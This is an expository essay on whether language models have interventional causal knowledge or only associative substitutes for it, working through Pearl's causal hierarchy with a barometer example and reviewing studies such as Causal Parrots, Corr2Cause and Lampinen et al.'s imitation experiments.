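# Do language models hold mechanistic causal knowledge or only associative substitutes for it?

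## What would count as mechanistic causal knowledge?

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what brings about what, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that a flat battery keeps a car from starting. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most everyday questions about causes correctly. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how they produce those answers. A model may represent causes and effects in a way that lets it work out what would happen if someone changed something, or it may instead store a vast number of regularities about which events, and which words, tend to go together. A stored regularity is an *associative substitute* for causal knowledge if it gives the right causal answer in familiar cases without representing what a change would do. Knowledge is *intervention-ready* if one can use it to work out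 the results of changes one has never seen before.

### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining on a huge body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t, of log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the logarithm of the probability of token xₜ given all the tokens before it. This formula has no term for causes. If "broke" tends to follow "the cup fell off the table and", training favours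 any internal arrangement that predicts "broke", whether or not that arrangement represents anything about gravity or china.

A network that has only been pretrained continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, describes three ways to change that. Developers show the model examples of good answers to imitate. They show it pairs of its own answers, marked with the one that people preferred (often a second network stands in for the people). They also set it tasks where a program can check the result, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that passes tests. Current models still follow this outline. Anthropic, for example, reports that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets and then trained it substantially further. The later stages reward answers that people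 like or that a program can verify, and they too leave open how the network arrives at those answers.

Correct causal answers are weak evidence of mechanistic knowledge. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a network can learn from sentences about a cup pushed off a table that "push" goes with "fall", without grasping gravity as a general law, and that such associations are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning. This argument shows what training makes possible, but it doesn't rule out that models do more, since some grasp of causal structure might itself help a network predict what people write. Still, a model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether pushing down a barometer's needle will bring on a storm could have picked up the answer from philosophers, who have used the barometer as a stock example for decades.

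### Three levels of causal question

The standard way to make the difference exact comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

The lowest level is association, a statistical dependence that lets one variable predict another as long as conditions stay the same. For example, sales records alone can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Association is written P(y | x), the probability that Y is y given that X is observed to be x.

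Intervention comes next. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes P(y | do(X = x)) for the probability of y if someone sets X to x. A shop's past sales do not by themselves show what would happen if the owner doubled the price, because past price rises may have happened under different market conditions.

The top level consists of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, given that Joe had two years of college and earns a certain salary, what would he earn if he had finished? The notation P(yₓ | x′, y′) means the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Anyone who can answer questions at this level can answer those at the two levels below it, but the reverse does not hold.

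Pearl added in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions "not encountered before", such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. Any current language model will answer the cigarette question at length, so the dispute is now about how machines produce such answers rather than whether they can.

### The barometer worked through

Pearl's levels are defined using structural causal models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines such a model as having four parts: the variables of interest; background variables that stand for chance and everything else left out; a rule for each variable of interest that fixes its value from its direct causes and the background variables that affect it; and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant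 and leaves all other rules unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show how seeing and doing come apart. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, and the barometer has no effect on the weather. With some invented numbers the example becomes a complete model:

- The pressure is low on 30 percent of days.
- A storm follows with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise.
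- The needle drops with probability 0.95 if the pressure is low and 0.05 otherwise.

Suppose someone looks at the barometer and sees that the needle is low. How likely is a storm? The needle is low on 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32 of all days. On most of those days the pressure really is low, so the probability of low pressure given a low needle is 0.285 / 0.32, or about 0.89. The chance of a storm is then

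P(storm | needle low) = 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72.

Now suppose someone pushes the needle down with a finger. In the model this means striking out the needle's rule and writing "needle = low" in its place. The needle no longer depends on the pressure, so its position is no longer evidence about the pressure, and the probability of low pressure stays at 0.3:

P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

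This is just the chance of a storm on any day. Both calculations average 0.8 and 0.1, but with different weights. Someone who sees a low needle should use weights of 0.89 and 0.11, and someone who pushes the needle down should use 0.3 and 0.7.

A counterfactual takes one more step. Suppose the pressure was low yesterday and a storm came, and we want to know whether it would have come if the pressure had been normal. We first use what happened to narrow down the background variables, then change the pressure to normal and work out the result with the same background. Suppose the storm's background variable u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a storm comes when u is below 0.8 on a low-pressure day or below 0.1 on a normal one. Because a storm came yesterday when the pressure was low, u must have been below 0.8. The probability that u was also below 0.1, and so that the storm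 would have come anyway, is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose an observer has recorded the pressure, the needle and the storms every day for years without ever touching the barometer. The records fit the model above, but they fit equally well a model in which the needle moves on its own and changes the pressure. In that second model, the needle drops on 32 percent of days, the pressure is low with probability 0.89 when the needle is low and about 0.02 when it is not, and storms depend on the pressure as before. Every combination of needle, pressure and storm occurs exactly as often in both models. But only in the second model would pushing the needle down raise the chance of a storm, to 0.72. People rightly reject that model because of what they know about needles and air, which is not in the records.

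Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes it as showing that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave the answers about interventions and counterfactuals underdetermined. Even a perfect record of which things occur together is generally compatible with several causal explanations, with different implications for what would happen if someone intervened. Ibeling and Icard show that, without assumptions, observation never settles every question about interventions.

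Experiments, in turn, do not generally settle counterfactuals. If the storm rule were changed so that a storm breaks on normal days when u is above 0.9, the probability of a storm on those days would still be 0.1, and every experiment on the pressure would give the same result as before. But u was below 0.8 for yesterday's storm, so the probability that it would have come had the pressure been normal would fall from 0.125 to zero.

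With suitable assumptions, the observer can answer causal questions without intervening. If the pressure is the only thing that affects both the needle and the storm, and neither of these affects the other or the pressure, the observer can calculate the 0.31 from the records. The observer can recover the whole model from observation alone under stronger assumptions, namely that every variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise that does not follow the bell curve, and that there are no hidden common causes.

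*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that making a neural network larger does not solve this problem. For any structural causal model, one can build a version out of neural networks that matches it at all three levels, so networks can express the right answers. But training on observational data does not pick out that version, because many others fit the observations just as well and give wrong answers about interventions.

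*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) also argues against language models that causal assumptions are not enough, because someone with the right causal diagram but the wrong frequencies has no guarantee of predicting the effects of interventions correctly. This is true for numerical answers, since nobody can calculate a figure like 0.31 without knowing how often the pressure is low. The argument is weaker for qualitative answers. The diagram is enough to show that pushing the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather, whatever the frequencies are.

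The theorem concerns data from passive observation, but language models learn from text, which also includes reports of experiments, instructions and explanations. So the theorem cannot show by itself that a language model lacks knowledge of what interventions would do. It does rule out the argument that a system that predicts well enough must know what causes what.

### Difference-makers and mechanisms

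Pearl's formalism presupposes some idea of what a cause is, and philosophers have offered two relevant accounts. Under James Woodward's interventionist account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. In an early version, Woodward (1997) argued that explanatory relations must support interventions, at least in principle, and must be invariant, meaning that they stay the same while various other things change.

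Woodward's later work sets four conditions that a change to X must meet to count as an intervention, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the barometer example, the push alone must determine the needle's position. The push must not affect the storm except through the needle, whereas giving a patient a pill can speed recovery through expectation even if the pill itself does nothing. It must not come from anything that also affects the storm. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is low will find that pushes and storms are correlated. Finally, the push must leave the storm's other causes unchanged.

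Critics have long called accounts of this type circular, because intervening is itself a form of causing. The objection is fair if the aim is to define causation in non-causal terms. It matters little for testing whether X causes Y, because the four conditions concern other causal relations and can hold whether or not X causes Y. These accounts also don't require that a person be able to carry out the intervention, so the moon's gravity can count as a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

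The mechanist account focuses instead on how a cause produces its effect. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. Its example is the passage of a signal between nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, and the binding changes that cell's electrical state. If a mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, the explanation is complete only if someone can say what activity each arrow stands for.

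Philosophers have since proposed many other definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives one by Woodward that combines the two accounts. He requires that the rules governing each part can be changed independently, so that we can see how altering a single part would change the output. The minimal definition that most philosophers in the field now accept omits this requirement, because the parts of some real mechanisms depend on each other too much to be changed one at a time.

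These accounts help separate two contrasts that people often confuse. One is between causal and associative knowledge, that is, between knowing that the pressure makes a difference to the storm and knowing only that low barometer readings and storms coincide. The other is between knowing *that* X makes a difference to Y and knowing *how* X produces Y. A doctor can know that smoking causes lung cancer, and give sound advice based on that knowledge, without being able to describe what smoke does to a cell. The doctor has causal knowledge in the full interventionist sense, but no knowledge of the mechanism. Some causes hardly have a mechanism to describe. For example, a gardener's failure to water a plant makes a difference to whether it dies, though no process runs from the gardener to the plant.

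Someone can also describe a mechanism without having causal knowledge of it, and for language models this may be the more important case. A common type of barometer contains a sealed metal capsule that swells when the pressure around it falls, and a set of levers that turns the swelling into movement of the needle. A student can recite this and still be unable to work out that piercing the capsule would let air in, equalize the pressure inside and outside, and stop the needle from responding to the weather. The student's recital names the parts and what they do, and it would pass as an explanation, but it is an associative substitute. Mechanistic causal knowledge requires both an account of how the effect comes about and the ability to work out from that account what a change to one of the parts would do.

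### Four criteria

None of this requires looking inside anyone's head, or inside a network. Intervention-ready knowledge ought to show in behaviour, in four ways.

1. *It separates seeing from doing.* Whoever has it expects a storm with probability 0.72 on finding the needle low and 0.31 after pushing it down. A system that gives the same answer to both questions is treating an association as a cause.

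2. *It predicts interventions never recorded.* For someone who has only ever watched a barometer on a wall, carrying it up a mountain is such a case: the needle drops because the air is thinner, and the valley below is no more likely to have a storm. This criterion carries a good deal of the weight, because a large enough store of remembered answers could satisfy any fixed list of familiar questions.

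3. *It changes only the affected part when one mechanism is altered.* Suppose a faulty barometer replaces the good one, and its needle drops on half of all normal days instead of 5 percent of them. The pressure and the storms carry on as before, and only the needle's value as evidence falls, so that a low needle now means a storm with probability 0.41. Someone with the causal model gets this by changing one number. Someone with only the old association between needles and storms has to collect new records, which is why this criterion matters most when conditions differ from those behind the training data. Where the parts of a system are too entangled to change separately, the criterion applies only loosely.

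4. *It serves prediction, explanation and action alike.* The same knowledge should lead a person to expect rain when the needle drops, to explain both the needle and the rain by the pressure, and to leave the needle alone when hoping for a dry afternoon. If a system predicts well from the needle and then recommends holding it up to keep the rain away, its prediction never rested on a causal model.

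Human knowledge only partly meets these criteria. People tend to overestimate their ability to explain how everyday devices work, so failing one criterion does not by itself distinguish a model from a person.

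## Can text alone teach a model what happens under intervention?

During pretraining, a language model reads text but does not intervene on the things the text describes. Some sentences, however, state the result of an intervention, such as "pushing a barometer's needle down won't bring rain", so the causal hierarchy theorem does not settle what a model can learn from text. The dispute is over how much it can learn from such sentences.

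### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that a language model can only repeat causal facts found in its training text. For example, a scientist can establish that altitude affects temperature from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges. A language model can pick up the same fact from a sentence on Wikipedia without receiving any measurements. On their view, the scientist understands the relationship, while the model merely knows it.

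They make the idea precise with a *meta structural causal model*, a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. Their worked example is the correlation of 0.79 across countries between chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates per head, which Franz Messerli reported in 2012. The likely explanation is that rich countries have more of both.

A simple version of the example needs three fair coin tosses per country. The first toss decides whether the country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if the second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if the third does. Poor countries have little of either. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates. Among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate the share is a half, because all of those countries are rich. But making a country eat more chocolate would not change its chance of having many laureates:

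P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(chocolate = much)) = 1/4

Someone who has only the statistics on chocolate and laureates cannot tell that the second figure is 1/4. A second model describes what people write about the first. Its only variable, W, has as its value the first model's causal diagram, which has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none between chocolate and laureates. Reading W is an observation, since it changes nothing, yet the reader learns that chocolate has no effect on laureates and can conclude that the second figure is 1/4. In general, a model M₂ is meta with respect to a model M₁ if observing M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁.

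This can exempt text from the theorem, which applies to data that come without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it in reply to the question was the best way to reduce the training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that language models give those answers. The researchers considered the first two steps close to infeasible and tested only the third.

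The definition of a meta model supports the conjecture less than it may seem to. In the chocolate example, the reader has to work out the answer 1/4, which is not written in W, by combining the diagram with a separate fact, the share of countries that have many laureates. With the same diagram and a few more frequencies, the reader could also work out what would happen if a poor country became rich. A network that had learned such diagrams and could use them this way would have knowledge it could use to predict the effects of interventions, even if that knowledge came only from text. The conjecture therefore needs the further premise that networks store causal facts as separate answers and cannot combine them. Its formal statement doesn't supply this premise, because training error measures performance only on the training text, which does not contain the questions that matter most.

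The experiments also leave the premise open. GPT-3 gave plausible answers to 61 percent of 36 questions about everyday physics, compared with 19 percent for Meta's OPT and 11 percent for Aleph Alpha's Luminous. GPT-4 reached 92 percent, though the researchers warned that its training data may have included their questions. The result that fits the conjecture least well comes from a small test with invented words. The models were asked, for example, whether Quab causes Wahrg if Quab causes Blaong and Blaong causes Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, and GPT-4 got all six. A defender of the conjecture can reply that GPT-4 had stored the pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z". But because that pattern works for any X, Y and Z, it is a rule of inference, though a very simple one, and applying it goes beyond reciting.

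*Rewriting History* (2025) tested how much models depend on having seen a fact, by adding relevant documents to the pretraining data or removing them. Adding documents generally helped models learn the fact and removing them hindered it, as the parrot account predicts. However, adding documents did not guarantee learning, and removing them did not always prevent it. When a model learned a fact despite the removal, it may have inferred the fact, or the researchers' search may have missed some documents.

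### Transmission and truth

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, reach a similar view from developmental psychology. They compare language models to writing, print and libraries, technologies for passing on what people already know. People can pass on a belief faithfully whether or not it is true. On their account, learners form causal theories differently, by acting on the world and revising their beliefs based on what happens. An ability that a text-trained model acquires can therefore be learned by imitation alone, while one it lacks may require contact with the world.

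They tested this on 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models. Each problem names a job but takes away the usual tool, for example holding a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The participant chooses between a coffee lid, which people associate with mug sleeves but which is no help, a plant pot, which would do the job, and an irrelevant succulent. One version of the task asks which object goes best with the mug sleeve ("imitation"), and the other asks which object to use ("innovation"). Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, report GPT-4's scores alongside the human ones:

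| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo scored only 58.9 percent on innovation. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for inventing new uses of tools. Gjerde and colleagues object that children beat GPT-4 by 9.3 points, but adults beat children by 10.5, and nobody infers from that larger gap that children struggle to innovate.

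They also wrote 20 new problems, made harder by including two associated objects instead of one. For example, a saucepan is a better choice than a screwdriver for driving in a nail without a hammer. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 85 percent when the prompt told it to assess each object before choosing, within a point of the average for 100 British adults. When it had to name an object immediately, it scored 12 to 14 points below the adults' average. In a second experiment with five more objects to choose from, people and models both did worse, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above chance.

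Some of these solutions may be in the training data, since campers do hammer in pegs with saucepans. The data is less likely to include digging a hole with a table tennis racket, another of the new problems. To solve it, a model has to pick out the relevant properties, such as being flat and stiff, and ignore the objects usually mentioned alongside spades. Text is evidently enough for a model to learn to recombine familiar facts in this way. But the study did not require anyone to discover anything new about rackets or plant pots, so it is barely relevant to the claim about truth-seeking. Yiu and colleagues rely more on experiments with the blicket detector for that claim, because the learner has to work out how an unfamiliar machine behaves.

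In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu put the claim more strongly, saying that models can summarize conventional wisdom but cannot evaluate it or improve on it as a young human can. AI systems proved a series of open mathematical conjectures in 2026, which is evidence against the idea that they only repeat what is known. But a proof is a deduction and doesn't involve learning what causes what in a physical system.

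The argument from imitation also assumes that the learner must have its own contact with the world. Somebody has to do the experiments, but it is less clear why that has to be the learner. Most geologists learned most of what they know about earthquakes from other people's reports.

### Text as a record of experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make the opposing case by distinguishing passive learning from observational data. Learning is passive if the learner does not choose its data, while data are observational if nobody intervened in the system that produced them. A student who reads the report of a drug trial learns passively, but the data come from an intervention. Text contains many reports of interventions, from clinical trials to programmers' accounts of which change fixed a bug.

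*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes the same point about textbooks, where a typical claim might be that clamping one variable breaks the spurious correlation between two others. It adds that language models learn the wording of such claims without experimenting, and that the wording matches real causes because the writers understood them. Zečević and colleagues could accept this, but they deny that a network can learn anything from such reports that applies to a system nobody has written about.

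Lampinen and colleagues argue that text alone can, in principle, teach a model what happens under intervention. Suppose a learner copies an expert who starts on every unfamiliar system by setting each variable in turn and watching the others. The routine is always the same, so it is easy to copy. Carrying it out on a new system gives the learner the information it needs to work out the causes there. The learner must still learn how to use that information, but nothing about passive learning rules this out.

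### Learning to experiment by imitation

They tried this in their main experiment, where each episode had five variables, A to E, connected by randomly chosen causal arrows of random strength. An expert program first set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner was a transformer, the type of network behind language models. During training, it only learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own.

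In every training episode, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, though the two could still be correlated because of common causes. In the test episodes, the best way to raise E was to set D, or to set another variable that acted on E through D. The trained agents experimented on each variable, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward, whereas a network that had only memorised which variables affect which would have ignored D. The agents' choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value of E or setting the variable most correlated with it.

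The agents did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experimenting phase with one in which agents could only watch the variables. Variety in the training data also mattered. The original agents trained on up to 1,277 different causal diagrams, while agents trained on 428 generalised less well and those trained on 195 generalised poorly.

Explanations helped in a second, more complex game, where objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one particular feature, but isn't told which feature that is. The player can first use a magic wand to change objects and test each feature. Agents learned this game much better if they also had to predict short explanations of the results, for example that the object was correct because its shape was unique.

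In another version there was no wand, and the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. When these unique features were later split across different objects, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations resolved an ambiguity in the rest of the data, as a causal assumption does for an observer of barometers.

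Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the wand game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four complete example games, in which only two of the three features earned the reward. In the test game, the third feature did. Chinchilla chose which object to change and how, saw whether its choice earned a reward, and then chose from three new objects. It succeeded with the third feature if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably if they included both. With neither, it failed to generalise to that feature.

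This result is more fragile than the agents' result. The researchers picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, judging them on the two features the examples covered. The result also depended on the example player testing colour, shape and texture in the same order every time. When the player instead stopped experimenting as soon as it knew the answer, and texture was the missing feature, the examples never showed a texture test, and Chinchilla's performance collapsed.

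Lampinen and colleagues showed that a passive learner can acquire a method for finding out causes. The method helps with a new system only if the learner can experiment on that system or at least receives the results of experiments. The finding extends from these agents to language models in general only if ordinary text, which is much messier than an expert's demonstrations, teaches a network the method rather than the phrases that usually accompany it. Current models don't depend on text alone, and Lampinen and colleagues expected that models would learn more robust causal strategies from training in which they act.

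### When observations and experiments disagree

Text mixes reports of experiments with a lot of plain correlation, and a learner may give the correlation too much weight. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied this with small transformers trained from scratch on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden common cause made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Each question came with four records from the world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value.

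When the records in the prompt were all observational, increasing the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100 percent did not help the models get the direction of the effect right. They predicted larger effects but kept copying the sign of the correlation. Getting the direction right depended on the kind of records in the prompt. In 50 worlds, models trained entirely on interventional examples got the direction right 7 times with observational records, 18 times with a mixture and 41 times with interventional records only. When Xun deleted the observational records from the mixed prompts, without retraining, the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds.

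These networks had about 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 41 tokens, so the figures may not carry over to large language models, although a version with 930 million parameters still reversed the direction more often with mixed records than with interventional records alone. The results show that including experiments in the training data is not enough, because a model can learn to use interventional evidence and still follow the correlation when given both.

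### Why frequencies matter

As with the barometer, a model that has learned the right causal diagram from text still needs frequencies to estimate an effect. Consider an invented drug that lowers the risk of death from 10 to 6 percent in younger patients and raises it from 10 to 16 percent in older ones. Age also influences who currently takes the drug, so the way to find the effect of giving it to everyone is to average over the age groups:

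P(death | do(drug)) = P(young) × 0.06 + P(old) × 0.16.

The diagram shows that this is the right formula, but it doesn't supply the numbers. If 70 percent of patients are young, the risk is 9 percent and the drug reduces deaths overall. If only half are young, the risk is 11 percent and the drug increases deaths. A model with the right diagram and the wrong age distribution can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

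Plečko and colleagues tested whether language models know frequencies of this kind. They drew 169 tasks from ten large datasets about the US population, on topics such as health, income, education and crime. In one task, the model estimates how likely people of a given age are to have ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means a model's probabilities are statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, and 0 means they are no better than a crude baseline, such as giving every answer the same probability.

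When asked directly for a probability, the best open-weight models, whose parameters are public, averaged 41 on questions that specified one characteristic of a person and 33 on questions that specified two to five. When the researchers instead asked about the person and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, the best averages were 22 and 17. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, did better than the open-weight models on a selection of the harder tasks. But giving everyone the population average would have scored 46 on those tasks, and the researchers note that if this baseline counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0.

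Plečko and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge of interventions must be limited too. This inference is weaker when the user supplies the frequencies or the model can calculate them from a dataset. The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained did not need to remember any frequencies, because the strengths of the causal links changed with every episode and the agents had to measure them again.

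## Are correct causal answers recalled or worked out?

A model can score well on causal questions by recalling the answers or by working them out. To find out which, researchers have checked whether models memorised the test, have written questions whose answers the models are unlikely to have read, and have changed the rules of tasks that models do well.

### Known causes

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, tested language models on a standard dataset of about a hundred pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature. The task is to decide which variable in each pair affects the other. Conventional methods infer this from measurements of the variables. The language models were given only the variables' names, and GPT-4 got 97 percent right, well ahead of the conventional methods.

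The dataset is public, so the researchers also showed GPT-4 part of an entry and asked for the rest. It filled in much of the missing text, so it had probably seen the dataset in training. They argued that this exposure could not explain all their results, because the models also did well on data published after their training ended.

This check detects only recall of the dataset itself. A model can know that mountains are cold without having seen the dataset, and it would do just as well on new questions about equally familiar facts. Anyone who thinks language models are causal parrots would therefore expect a score like 97 percent. A stricter test has to use questions that can't be answered by remembering facts about the world.

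### Causes from bare correlations

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a test, called Corr2Cause, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each of its more than 200,000 questions has two to six variables, named only by letters, and a list of which ones correlate and which are independent. The task is to decide whether a causal claim follows.

One item has three variables. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. Does it follow that A directly causes C? In a version with everyday names, A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. The question assumes that there are no other variables and no causal loops, and that independence never results from two effects that happen to cancel out. The answer takes three steps:

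1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between A and B, because they are independent. This leaves A – C – B, with the directions unknown.
2. List the possible directions: A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B, and A → C ← B.
3. Rule out the first three, because each would make A and B correlate. Only A → C ← B remains, so A does directly cause C.

Now suppose A and B do correlate, but become independent once C is held fixed. Only the first three diagrams fit this pattern. A causes C in just one of them, so the claim no longer follows and the right answer is "no". A barometer's needle (A), storms (B) and air pressure (C) show the same pattern.

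Jin and colleagues score models by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid claims to which it says "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

About 15 percent of the claims in the test set are valid. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. That comparison makes GPT-4 look better than it should, because a program that always answers "yes" would score 26 (a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1). GPT-4 accepted none of the valid claims that one variable directly causes another, but it accepted every valid claim that two variables have a common cause, along with most of the invalid claims of that kind.

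Models have shown the same tendency to infer causes in other tests. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) suggest that this tendency comes from the training text, where writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models, however, often infer no cause even when the text supports one.

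Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on Corr2Cause questions. The best, a small text classifier called RoBERTa-Large, scored 94.7. But its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. The largest GPT-3 model fell from 85.5 to 47.0 after the renaming. Some of the original wording was a clue to the answer. The phrase "a cause for", for example, appeared mostly in claims that did not follow. The fine-tuned models had learned an associative substitute that worked only when the questions kept their usual form.

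### Reasoning models on the same test

The three steps above follow the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked models a separate question for each step and included each answer in the next question. This improved the scores of five models, and the results held up when the researchers renamed variables and reworded claims.

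Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried this with reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They either described the whole algorithm in one prompt or gave the model four prompts in sequence. The F1 scores were:

| | One prompt | Four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
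| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

The models evidently worked out many of the answers. Memorised facts about the world cannot produce these scores, because the variables are only letters, and the researchers did not train the models on the questions.

Performance fell in the later steps. With four prompts, o3-mini almost perfectly identified which variables were linked (an F1 of 1.00) and found patterns like A → C ← B (0.99). It scored 0.95 when working out the remaining directions and 0.84 when deciding whether the claim held in every remaining diagram. Part of this decline comes from earlier errors carried forward. The last step also requires considering several possible diagrams, and someone who considers only one will accept claims that are false in others.

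These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 29, because Jin and colleagues did not tell GPT-4 which method to use. The newer results show that reasoning models can carry out a causal method on unfamiliar material, but the experiment did not test whether they can choose the method without being told.

### Letting a model ask about interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the common training methods have a built-in limit. Their theorem concerns a system that scores answers by giving weights to fixed features of the text. If two candidate answers have nearly the same features, their scores can differ by at most

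B × κ × √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights, κ limits the size of the features, and δ measures how different the two texts are. If δ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the largest possible difference shrinks to a tenth. In descriptions of large causal systems, the few words that decide the answer make up a tiny part of the text, so the right and wrong answers become hard to tell apart.

The theorem depends on the idealisation that training leaves a network's features almost unchanged. Roy and Parbhoo's main example is also a poor fit for Corr2Cause. They say that the chain V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and the fork V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ require opposite answers despite implying the same correlations. But a claim in Corr2Cause follows only if it holds in every diagram that fits the correlations, so a model never has to choose between these two.

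Their remedy takes the final decision away from the language model. The model first proposes several causal diagrams, which start out equally probable. A separate program then picks the most informative question of the form "does this variable change if someone sets that one?", and the model answers it. The program multiplies the probability of each diagram consistent with the answer by 0.9 and that of each other diagram by 0.1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two diagrams, one answer moves the probabilities from 50–50 to 90–10, and a second answer favoring the same diagram moves them to about 99–1.

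With this procedure, GLM-5.1's score on Corr2Cause rose from 34 to 93, and LLaMA-7B's, a much smaller model from 2023, rose from 27 to 73. Nobody carried out any interventions; the model that had failed the original question answered the questions about interventions using the same list of correlations. The procedure therefore added no evidence about the system, so the gain must come from breaking up the problem and leaving the bookkeeping to a program.

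Roy and Parbhoo also report that the advantage over fine-tuning grows in systems of 7 to 24 variables. This is hard to interpret because the right answer to every question in the larger test is "no", so a program that always said "no" would get full marks. Their starting score for GLM-5.1, which reasoned step by step, was low, while Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found a score of 66 for the older o3-mini. The prompts may explain the difference, since o3-mini's prompt described the algorithm.

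### News from after training

Researchers can also rule out recall by testing models on events that happened after their training data ends. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from a model's parameters or the text it is given, from "level-2" reasoning, which can derive new causal knowledge. They built their test, CausalProbe-2024, from news published after 1 January 2024. The four models they tested had training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023.

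All four models did worse on the new questions than on older tests, some of which were probably in their training data. On the hard version of CausalProbe-2024, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70 percent and Llama 2 7B got about half the questions right. Because the news stories used everyday language, Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the material being new rather than to its wording. They conclude that the models were capable only of level-1 reasoning.

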